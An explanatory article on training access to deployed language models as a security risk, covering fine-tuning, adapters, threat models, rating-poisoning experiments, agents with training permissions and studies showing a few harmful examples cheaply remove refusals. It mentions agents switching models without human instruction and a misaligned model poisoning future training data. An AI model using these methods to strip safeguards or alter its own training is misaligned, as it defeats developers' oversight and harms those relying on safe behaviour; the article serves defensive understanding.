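# Training access to a deployed AI model: why it counts as a risk and how to restrict it

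## What training does to a model that is already in use

Training access to an AI model is the ability to cause further training on the model and then use the result or have other people use it. It matters most for models already in use, whether a company serves them over the internet or has released them for download. By that stage the developer has trained the model to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help with a crime, and other people rely on that behaviour. Further training can change it, so people who assess the security of an AI system ask whether an attacker could train the model. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

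### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program takes in text as numbers, multiplies it by one grid of weights after another, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The leading models of 2025 had more than a trillion, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of training experiments that the AI company Thinking Machines published that September. The weights are set by training rather than written by hand.

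Training needs a measure of error, called the loss function and written L(θ), where θ (theta) stands for the whole list of weights. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a body of text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A lower loss means the model better predicts whatever text the trainer has chosen.

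One gradient step then changes the weights as follows:

θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of weights before the step and θ' the list after it. The gradient, ∇L(θ), has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The learning rate, η (eta), is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Because of the minus sign, every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the gradient's entries in one backward sweep through the network, which makes the step practical with billions of weights.

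*Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with two weights, x₁ and x₂, and the loss 0.1x₁² + 2x₂². At the starting point, x₁ = −5 and x₂ = −2, the loss is 10.5 and the gradient is (−1, −8). With a learning rate of 0.2, one step moves the weights to −4.8 and −0.4, and the loss falls to about 2.6. The second weight moves eight times as far as the first because the loss is eight times as steep in its direction. With a learning rate above 0.5, the second weight would overshoot the minimum by more at each step, and training would diverge. The standard training methods for neural networks repeat this same operation, with refinements.

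The formula uses the training data only to compute L, and it has no term for whether the data are good or bad. An attacker who trains a model to be cruel therefore runs the same computation as a developer who trains it to be courteous, but on different text.

When someone uses a model without training it, their text is input and the weights θ stay fixed. A long conversation can steer the model considerably, but the next user begins from the same weights. A change to the weights, by contrast, carries over into every later conversation with that copy of the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys updates to the weights and leaves out attacks that work purely through prompts, examples in the conversation or retrieved documents.

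Training a model also takes more computation and memory than running it. For an N by N grid of weights, Thinking Machines count N² multiplications per token to use it and another 2N² to train it, so training takes about three times as much computation per token. Memory is the tighter constraint, because the trainer must store gradients and other running records as well as the weights. Training all of a model's weights usually takes around ten times as many chips as generating text with it. On these figures, someone with just enough hardware to run a model cannot retrain all of it.

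### Fine-tuning and adapters

A language model's original training, called pre-training, teaches it to predict the next token in text, using tens of trillions of tokens for a leading model in 2025. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual order in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. The model trains first on a large amount of raw, low-quality internet text, then on small, carefully made sets of ideal answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, with a signal that comes from human comparisons between answers.

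In supervised fine-tuning, the data are pairs of a context x and a target y that the model should produce, such as a question and its ideal answer or an article and its summary. The loss is the one described above, summed over the tokens of the target:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where yₜ is the target's t-th token, y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the target tokens before it, and P is the probability the model assigns with weights θ. Training starts from the pre-trained weights, θ₀, and ends at θ₀ + Δθ. Everything the fine-tuning has done is in Δθ.

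In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the gradient step makes the better ones more likely, so no target answers are needed. In one common version, the model tries each prompt several times and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt. Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the right answer is weighted by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25. If all four attempts had failed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that problem. The method therefore works on tasks the model already sometimes gets right. The reward can come from an automatic check, as it does here, or from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer,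 which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Both kinds of fine-tuning take far less computation than pre-training, mainly because they use so little data. A set of 10,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each contains 10 million tokens. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so one supervised pass over this set takes about a millionth of the computation needed to pre-train the same model on 10 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning also requires computation to generate the attempts, but it adds very little information to the weights. Thinking Machines estimate that each attempt provides about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits.

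If the change is that small, storing it in a full set of new weights is wasteful. An adapter is a small set of added weights that the trainer adjusts in place of the full model. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. For a weight matrix W it leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on:

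W' = W + γBA

The constant γ (gamma) scales the addition. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, can be tiny. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds about 98,000. By adapting only some of GPT-3's matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saved result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, although running it still requires the full original model. Whoever holds the weights can add BA into W permanently or keep it separate and swap it out. Keeping it separate lets a company serve many customers from one copy of the model in memory, each with their own adapter.

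Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On small to medium supervised data sets, the larger adapters did as well as full fine-tuning if they covered all the layers, but they fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough. Training the adapters took about two thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites the TiNA project, which used this kind of reinforcement learning to substantially improve a model's reasoning for about $9. That model had 1.5 billion weights, which is very small by current standards, so the price does not apply to large models.

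Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can differ even when they score equally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different mathematical structure. A finding about how safe a model remains after one kind of fine-tuning may therefore not hold for the other, so it helps to check which kind an experiment used.

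### Refusals and filters

After pre-training, a model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. It continues text, and its training text includes plenty that its developer would not want it to reproduce. Developers then train it to refuse, using the two methods just described. In supervised fine-tuning, they can pair harmful requests with refusals as target answers, so each gradient step raises the probability of refusing. In RLHF, human raters can prefer a refusal to a harmful reply, and the reward follows their preference. The model then tends to answer dangerous requests with a reply such as "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I cannot do that", which Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) gives as typical of ChatGPT.

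Safety training makes a model less likely to give a harmful answer, but it does not necessarily remove the knowledge behind that answer. NIST describes attackers who try to recover harmful capabilities that safety training has suppressed. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and French, so further training can change it. Stanford HAI reported in 2023 that users who can modify a model could remove its safeguards.

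An internal safeguard is safe behaviour trained into the weights, such as a trained refusal. An external safeguard is a protection outside the weights, such as an output filter. The filter is a separate program that reads the model's reply before the user does and withholds it if it looks dangerous. Training the model does not change the filter. Someone who trains the refusals out of a model on a company's servers still has to get the answers past the company's filter, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without one.

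System prompts don't fit this division well. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text, and NIST lists it alongside RLHF as a technical restriction on misuse. The instructions are outside the weights, but they work only to the extent that training has made the model follow them, so changing the weights can disable them too.

### Threat models and risk conditions

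Whether training access is dangerous depends on who has it. Security engineers describe this in a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. (NIST's definition of *threat modeling* is broader and also covers the defender's side.) For a fine-tuning service, through which customers submit data and receive access to a model trained on it, the threat model might describe a paying customer who wants answers that the original model refuses to give, and who can upload data and query the resulting model but cannot see its weights. The same customer would be a weaker attacker without the ability to upload data. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring the risks to machine-learning systems, has the system's owner fill in a separate questionnaire for each kind of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, because their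 abilities differ.

A risk condition is a fact about a system that an attack needs to succeed, so removing it blocks the attack. NIST's similar term, *predisposing condition*, is broader, since it covers anything that raises or lowers the likelihood that a threat ends in harm. CERT/CC's *Attack Requirements*, part of a widely used scheme for rating software flaws, is closer in meaning because it records whether an attack depends on particular conditions in how the system is deployed.

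FRAME expresses this idea arithmetically. It scores each of an attack's feasibility factors from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present) and multiplies the scores. Three factors at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Lowering the last to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.072, which makes the attack harder but still possible. Lowering it to 0 makes the product 0 whatever the other scores are, and only this removes a risk condition in the strict sense.

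Multiplying the factors can give an impossible attack a score above zero. An attacker who sees only a model's final decisions receives some feedback, so that factor scores above zero even when the attack requires full access to the model. Shapira and colleagues had to add a special rule that sets the score of such an attack to zero. A risk condition should therefore specify the kind of access an attack needs, such as "The attacker can submit training data and then query the trained model", because "The attacker has some access to the model" is too vague.

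A risk condition is distinct from an attack, and both are distinct from the harm that may follow. A company that lets anonymous customers fine-tune its model has created a risk condition, which may persist for years while every customer does honest work. If a customer submits data designed to remove the model's refusals, that is an attack. Harm occurs if someone then uses the altered model to write malicious software and shuts down a hospital's computers with it. NIST defines risk as typically a function of the severity of an adverse impact and the likelihood that it occurs. Removing the risk condition lowers the likelihood of a shutdown but not its severity.

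Restricting training access does not block every way of causing the same harm. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, requires only query access, the ability to send the model messages. Customers could still try one if the company closed its fine-tuning service.

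## Who can train a deployed model, and what counts as training

Many people may be able to change a deployed model's weights, including customers of a fine-tuning service, engineers, and thieves with a copy of the weights. In some systems, ordinary users can do it by clicking thumbs-up. These people control very different parts of the training, and splitting training access into four powers makes the differences easier to see.

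### Four powers

Supplying data means deciding which examples the model trains on. Choosing the objective and settings means deciding what the loss or reward measures, how large the gradient steps are, how long training lasts and which weights it may change. Seeing training feedback, such as loss values or sample answers from the partly trained model, lets a person tell whether training is working and adjust the next attempt. Using or distributing the result means getting answers from the altered model, or getting other people to rely on it.

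An attacker must use or distribute the changed model, since it does no harm until someone runs it. They also need some control over the training data or the objective. Either can be enough, because bad examples can change a model trained with an ordinary loss, and a bad reward function can change one trained on ordinary prompts. Feedback from training, such as loss values, makes an attack easier but isn't required, and someone who slips examples into another company's data set may never see any.

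Li and colleagues' May 2026 survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle sorts attackers into four types of access. With training data manipulation, the attacker adds malicious examples to a fine-tuning set but can't reach the weights. The research covered in the survey assumes this type of access most often. With white-box parameter access, the attacker reads and modifies the weights directly. With adapter distribution, the attacker publishes a backdoored adapter for others to download. With black-box access to a fine-tuning interface, the attacker can only upload data and observe the output.

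These types describe where an attacker gets in, and some of them combine several powers. White-box access, for example, gives control over data, objective and feedback, but it doesn't determine whether anyone else will use the altered weights. An engineer who can edit a reward function but can't change the weights doesn't clearly fit any of the types. NIST includes this capability, which it calls source code control, in a list of attacker capabilities for predictive systems such as spam filters. The same list separates control over a training example from control over its label, the "right answer" attached to it, and that distinction matters for user ratings.

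### Routes to the weights

The table shows which powers each route usually gives.

| Route | Supply data | Choose objective and settings | See training feedback | Use or distribute the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own copies only |
| Fine-tuning service | Yes, subject to the provider's checks | Only the options on offer | Only what the provider reports | Through the provider's interface |
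| Stolen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own copies only |
| Compromised training system | Usually | Often | Often | Reaches all the developer's users |
| Insider | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Reaches all the developer's users |
| User ratings | Prompts and ratings, but not responses | No | Only the updated model's answers | Reaches all the developer's users |
| Federated learning | Yes, on one's own device | Yes, on one's own device | Yes, through each new set of weights | Reaches all users of the shared model |

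Downloading an open-weight model gives the most freedom. The downloader picks the data, writes the loss function, monitors the loss and runs the result without the developer's filters. They can't alter the copies other people already have, but they can publish their own version for others to adopt. Hardware is the main limit. The paper *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* argued in 2023 that two lines of research were easing this limit, one by reducing the computation fine-tuning needs and the other by letting more people share it. Adapters do both. The paper predicts that easier fine-tuning will help malicious non-state groups and make it harder to tell who is responsible for a harm, but it does not weigh these risks against the benefits.

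Someone who steals a model's weights gains the powers over it that its developer meant to reserve for itself, including the ability to train it. The thief still needs hardware large enough for the model, and publishing an altered copy could reveal the theft.

A fine-tuning service gives its customers much less training access. Some services let the customer set the number of passes through the data or the learning rate, and some report loss values while the job runs, so two services with the same upload form can give different amounts of access. In both cases, the provider decides who may query the trained model.

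If attackers break into the developer's own training system, the developer distributes the altered model for them, an advantage that someone who downloads the model lacks. *Development-time threats*, by the software security non-profit OWASP, divides such attacks into three groups: manipulating the training data, manipulating the weights or the code and settings that produce them, and tampering with a model at a supplier before the developer obtains it. What attackers can change depends on the access they gain. Write access to a data store gives control over only the data, while a malicious software library that runs during training could reach the data, the weights and the loss function. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, traces these entry points. It notes that developers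 often start from someone else's pre-trained network, reuse existing data sets and rely on shared frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, any of which an attacker might have altered beforehand.

Insiders vary as much as intruders do in how many of the four powers they hold. An engineer on the training team may hold all four. A data labeller controls only some data, but Berghoff and colleagues still advise developers to check how reliable their labellers are. Many labellers work outside the company. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of data sources for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which includes the public internet, data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who agreed to let the company train on their data.

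In federated learning, many devices train one model together without pooling their data. A phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word is a typical use. A central server sends the current weights to the devices, each device trains on its own data and returns the change it made, and the server averages the changes:

θ' = θ + Σ wₖΔₖ

Here Δₖ is the change from device k and wₖ is that device's share of the average, with the shares adding up to 1. If 1,000 devices have equal shares, one malicious device's change has a weight of one thousandth. The device can offset this small weight by sending a very large change, unless the server caps the size. NIST classes this as control of the model rather than of the training data, because the device sends changes to the weights. Each round also gives the device a fresh copy of the weights, so its owner may be able to keep that copy and train it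 privately, as someone who downloaded the model could.

### Ratings that change the model for everyone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could put false facts and insecure code into a chatbot just by rating its answers, when the provider retrains the model on ratings. Such a user seems to have little power, since they can't write the answers and thousands of other people are rating too.

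The attacker chooses a prompt and rates the model's response thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't write the response. This reverses an attack that NIST's taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the example but not its label. To get the example they want, the attacker uses a prompt that makes the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. The randomness matters because if the model never makes the false statement, the attacker has nothing to reward, as with the mathematics problem that the model failed four times out of four. If the model always makes it, rewarding it can do little to make it more frequent.

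Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single ratings. Its loss for one rated response is

L(θ) = 1 − σ(fβ(r − z))

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become since training began, z is a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall, β is a positive constant, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take β as 1 and z as 0. A response with a thumbs-up starts with a loss of 0.5, and doubling its probability lowers the loss to 0.33. With a thumbs-down, the same doubling raises the loss to 0.67. The user's click therefore decides whether the gradient step makes the response more likely or less likely.

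Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker. They also checked their results on a Qwen model of similar size. Before the attack, the model picked a false statement about an invented animal called a wag in 5% of multiple-choice questions. This rose to 51% after the attack, and to 65% when the attacker also included the target question in the prompt. An attacker who could write the training examples directly reached 97%, so having to work through the model's own responses weakened the attack but did not prevent it. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a provider that checked only such scores would probably miss the attack.

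Open questions, such as "What is a wag?", were much harder to corrupt. With up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news. With 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, since the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its solutions with the standard 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new, which would mean that ratings threaten a coding assistant's habits more than its knowledge.

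The results also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, the poisoned choice gained only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and appeared in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but the DPO effects look much weaker.

In the financial-news test, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, so a large volume of honest ratings may not offset a few bad ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the success rate was still 73%, and one person could submit 100 ratings in an afternoon. The experiment shows that someone with no access to the weights, the code or the text of the answers can have a form of training access if the company retrains on their ratings. It doesn't show that 100 ratings would be enough among tens of millions, or against a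 company that discards suspicious ratings before training.

### Automated accounts and AI agents

Ratings can come from automated accounts, which can submit them in large numbers and make them look as if they came from unrelated people. OWASP gives a similar example, in which an attacker creates fake accounts to post favourable reviews so that a system trained on those reviews recommends certain products more often.

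Companies also give accounts to their own software. A scheduled program might collect a week's ratings, start a training run and put the new weights into service without anyone logging in. Its account has most of the powers in the table, and anyone who steals its password or can edit the program has them too.

This matters more with AI agents, which are systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as a command line or a code editor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that AI companies increasingly use their systems to build the next version. Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports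 that the company's researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once.

An agent could write most of a company's code from an account that can't start a training run, so its share of the work doesn't show what permissions it has. The kind of work it does matters more. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes OpenAI's agents as mostly writing code, running evaluations, fixing research infrastructure and monitoring runs. Monitoring a training run means reading its loss values. Fixing the code that prepares data can mean changing which examples the model sees, and fixing the training program can mean changing the training objective. An agent with permission to do all three on a production system has three of the four powers.

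People at OpenAI still decide whether to deploy a system, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human approval of a release limits the agent's control over the result, but it doesn't remove the agent's training access. An engineer who can quietly change the data for a model that colleagues will later approve has training access, and so does an agent in the same position. Reviewing the agent's changes to the code and data before they take effect is a stronger check than approving the finished model.

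In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also compared agents with staff, and expected not to give its model Claude Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single human insider without further safeguards. That limit is sensible, but some insiders can train the model, so it could still allow training access. A company can also run thousands of copies of an agent under permissions it designed for one person. The report lists poisoning the training data of future models among the ways a misaligned model could do damage. It describes checks against this, including mandatory human review of code before it enters shared codebases and automatic monitoring of at least 10% of most users' prompts to the company's coding agent.

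The agent can pose a risk without having harmful aims of its own. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads may be able to steer it and use whatever training access it has. An agent could also misunderstand an honest request and change the wrong training settings. An assessment of who can train a model should therefore list agents and other software accounts alongside people.

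### Hard cases

A person has training access only if some computation changes the model's stored weights, or an adapter loaded with them, in response to data or a reward, and the person can use the changed model or get others to use it. Checking these two conditions settles most borderline cases.

Instructions in a prompt don't count as training, and neither do documents that a system looks up and adds to the prompt, because both leave the weights unchanged. OWASP treats tampering with such documents as a form of data poisoning, reasoning that they control the model's behaviour just as training data do and need the same protection. That makes sense for a team deciding which files to guard, but an operator can remove the effect of a poisoned document by deleting it, whereas deleting a training example after the training run leaves its effect in the weights.

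Prefix tuning counts as training, although it looks like prompting. It puts a sequence of numbers, rather than words, in front of the user's text inside the model. Gradient steps set those numbers, so the prefix is a kind of adapter, and Li and colleagues list prefix tuning with other fine-tuning methods.

Some chatbots save facts about a user from one conversation to the next. This saved memory usually isn't training, even though it lasts. The service typically stores notes as text and adds them to that user's later prompts, so the model's weights don't change and other users see no difference. Memory would count as training if the service used each person's conversations to train an adapter for them, or if it later put the saved notes into a training set.

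Loading a finished adapter involves no training, but the person who trained it gains training access to the combined model when someone else puts the adapter into use. A company that lets customers load any adapter onto a model has therefore given them training access, even if it offers no training service, as long as they can train a compatible adapter elsewhere. Customers can do this when the model's weights are open.

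**Direct edits.** Some methods calculate a change to particular weights and write it in, without the usual long series of gradient steps. BadEdit, an example in the survey by Li and colleagues, uses about 15 examples to install a backdoor. This counts as training because the weights are changed in response to data. In the survey's own tests, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones, so they may be less worrying, but they still count as training. Setting a block of weights to zero by hand isn't training, because the change doesn't respond to data. This exception hardly matters in practice, since anyone who can write zeros into the weights can also overwrite them with weights they have trained.

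**Merging.** People sometimes combine two fine-tuned versions of the same model by averaging their weights. If both started from θ₀, and fine-tuning changed one by Δ₁ and the other by Δ₂, an equal average is

θ₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

Averaging the models uses no data or reward, so it is not training. But half of each earlier change carries over, so someone who contributes a maliciously trained version may influence everyone who uses the merged model. That contributor has training access to the merged model, just as the maker of a shared adapter does. If the person merging the models adjusts the proportions to score well on a set of examples, that adjustment is also training.

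**A separate model trained on the outputs.** Someone can collect a deployed model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. This training changes only the imitator, so the person has training access to their own model and only query access to the one they copied. But if a provider distils its own chatbot into a cheaper model and then serves that model to customers, anyone who could tamper with the collected answers would have had a way to train a deployed model.

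**Swapping models.** Irregular, an AI security lab, observed agents switching to a different underlying model without human instruction (Collins, 2026, *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*). Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification", but replacing one finished model with another changes no weights, so it isn't training. It does give the agent control over which model people use. If the agent can also train a model elsewhere and switch to it, the two permissions together amount to training access, though neither does alone.

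## Why training access undoes safeguards

Training access would matter much less if a model's safeguards survived further training. The case that they don't survive is an argument with four premises:

1. A model's internal safeguards are tendencies that it learned in training.
2. Further training can reverse a learned tendency.
3. The reversal costs little.
4. The model is still capable afterwards.

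If all of these premises are true, someone with training access can defeat the protections that depend on the model's weights. The premises about cost and capability matter as much as the other two. Almost no one could afford a reversal that cost as much as pre-training, and a model that never refused but could no longer answer a chemistry question correctly would be of little use to a criminal.

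### Refusal is a learned tendency

Models refuse harmful requests because developers trained them to. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models on 330 harmful instructions, before and after safety training. Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions before the training and to none after it. Google's Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 85.4% before and 2.1% after.

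The claim that training access undoes safeguards applies to refusals, but it doesn't cover protections that leave the model without a dangerous ability. A developer can build in this kind of protection by leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data or by training a skill away. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). An attacker who trained away that model's refusals would still have to teach it whatever hacking skill it now lacks, which is probably harder than removing the refusals.

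### A toy example of reversal

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and only two possible replies to a harmful request. It refuses with probability σ(w) and complies with probability 1 − σ(w), where

σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

Safety training has left w at 3, so the model refuses 95% of the time. An attacker now trains it on examples of complying. The loss is −log(1 − σ(w)), whose slope works out as σ(w). With a learning rate of 1, each gradient step is

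w' = w − σ(w)

| Steps taken | w | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.05 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 4 | −0.20 | 45% |

After four steps the model complies more often than it refuses. Each step is as large as the current probability of refusing, so the weight changes fastest when the model is most likely to refuse. Stronger safety training therefore protects less than its test scores suggest. With w at 10, the model would comply with about one harmful request in 22,000, yet eleven steps would bring its refusal rate below one half.

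The toy model omits most of what makes the real question hard. Its starting weight and learning rate are arbitrary, so the number of training steps isn't a prediction for a real model. One weight controls the reply to every harmful request, so training on a few requests changes the answers to all the others by assumption. The toy model has no knowledge for the training to damage. It also leaves out that a real reply is a string of tokens and that a real provider may reject the training data or filter the answers.

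Even so, a real model changed about as quickly. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then gave it their 330 test instructions. In this experiment, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so a small number of examples changed the model's answers to many other requests.

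### What reversal costs

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the widely cited evidence on cost in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They attacked two models by training them on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they could only upload data and choose the number of passes through it. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, they had the weights.

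The test used 330 newly written requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and the same job on Llama took five gradient steps. The developers' own safety training used thousands or millions of examples. OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time but did not stop these jobs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the result to OpenAI before publishing it, so it describes the company's 2023 service and may not apply to later versions.

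Larger and newer models cost more to alter, though still not much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues reportedly spent about $500 fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which cut its refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 100% to 5%. The Kimi figures deserve some caution because they come second-hand, from Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

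These prices cover only computation. An attacker also needs the skill to run a training job and a reason to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. That reduces the number of likely attackers but does little to stop a determined one, who can also give the modified model to people without the skill.

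#### Damage without an attacker

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. With Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. With Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt. Llama's rate also rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on a collection of questions about images.

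One possible reason is that new training overwrites some of the old. Another is that helpfulness and refusal conflict, so training on many examples of the model following instructions makes it more likely to comply in general. In the toy model, such examples would lower w slightly, even though every request in them was harmless. After training, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more easily than others in both models.

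How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards depends on the model and the task. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, but training on school mathematics problems raised it only to 3.3%. A safety-trained Gemma model stayed below 3% after training on either task or on a third, writing database queries. A company that fine-tunes a model for an honest purpose therefore can't tell in advance whether doing so will weaken the safeguards. A 2023 paper describes a hypothetical chatbot for high school students whose makers trust the original safety training and never test the version they deploy.

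### Why so few steps are enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that ten examples can undo safety training that took many more because the training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Safety-trained Llama began its replies to their harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. After such an opening, a refusal is the likely continuation in ordinary language, so the model needs no further safety training to produce one. The pre-trained Llama, which had not been safety-trained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

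The probability of a whole harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the two factors are 0.7 and 0.9 before safety training, so their product is 0.63. Safety training could bring the product down to 0.009 by cutting the first factor to 0.01 and leaving the second unchanged. The model would look safe in tests, but an attacker would only have to restore the first factor, because safety training didn't remove the harmful continuation.

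Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the probabilities that pre-trained and safety-trained versions of models gave to each token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The usual training methods make this pattern likely. People who write example answers for training have no reason to write one that starts to give bomb-making instructions and then declines. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise.

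The same pattern appears when harmful fine-tuning reverses the training. A safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss and gradient are largest there. The first gradient steps therefore mostly change the model's predictions for those opening tokens, which the refusal depends on, much as the toy model's weight changes fastest when refusal is most likely.

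Shallow safety training helps to explain why safeguards can be reversed so quickly, but a deeper safeguard is still a set of learned weights, and further training can undo it. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested deeper training by giving a Llama model 256 extra examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. With forty tokens supplied, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model also lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke it, although in several cases the damage was smaller.

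*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a harmful reply becomes easier to identify from the model's internal activity as the reply goes on, if that activity is measured at the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. So a model can contain information about the harm deep into a reply without acting on it, and "shallow" describes its behaviour better than its internal state.

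### What the altered model can still do

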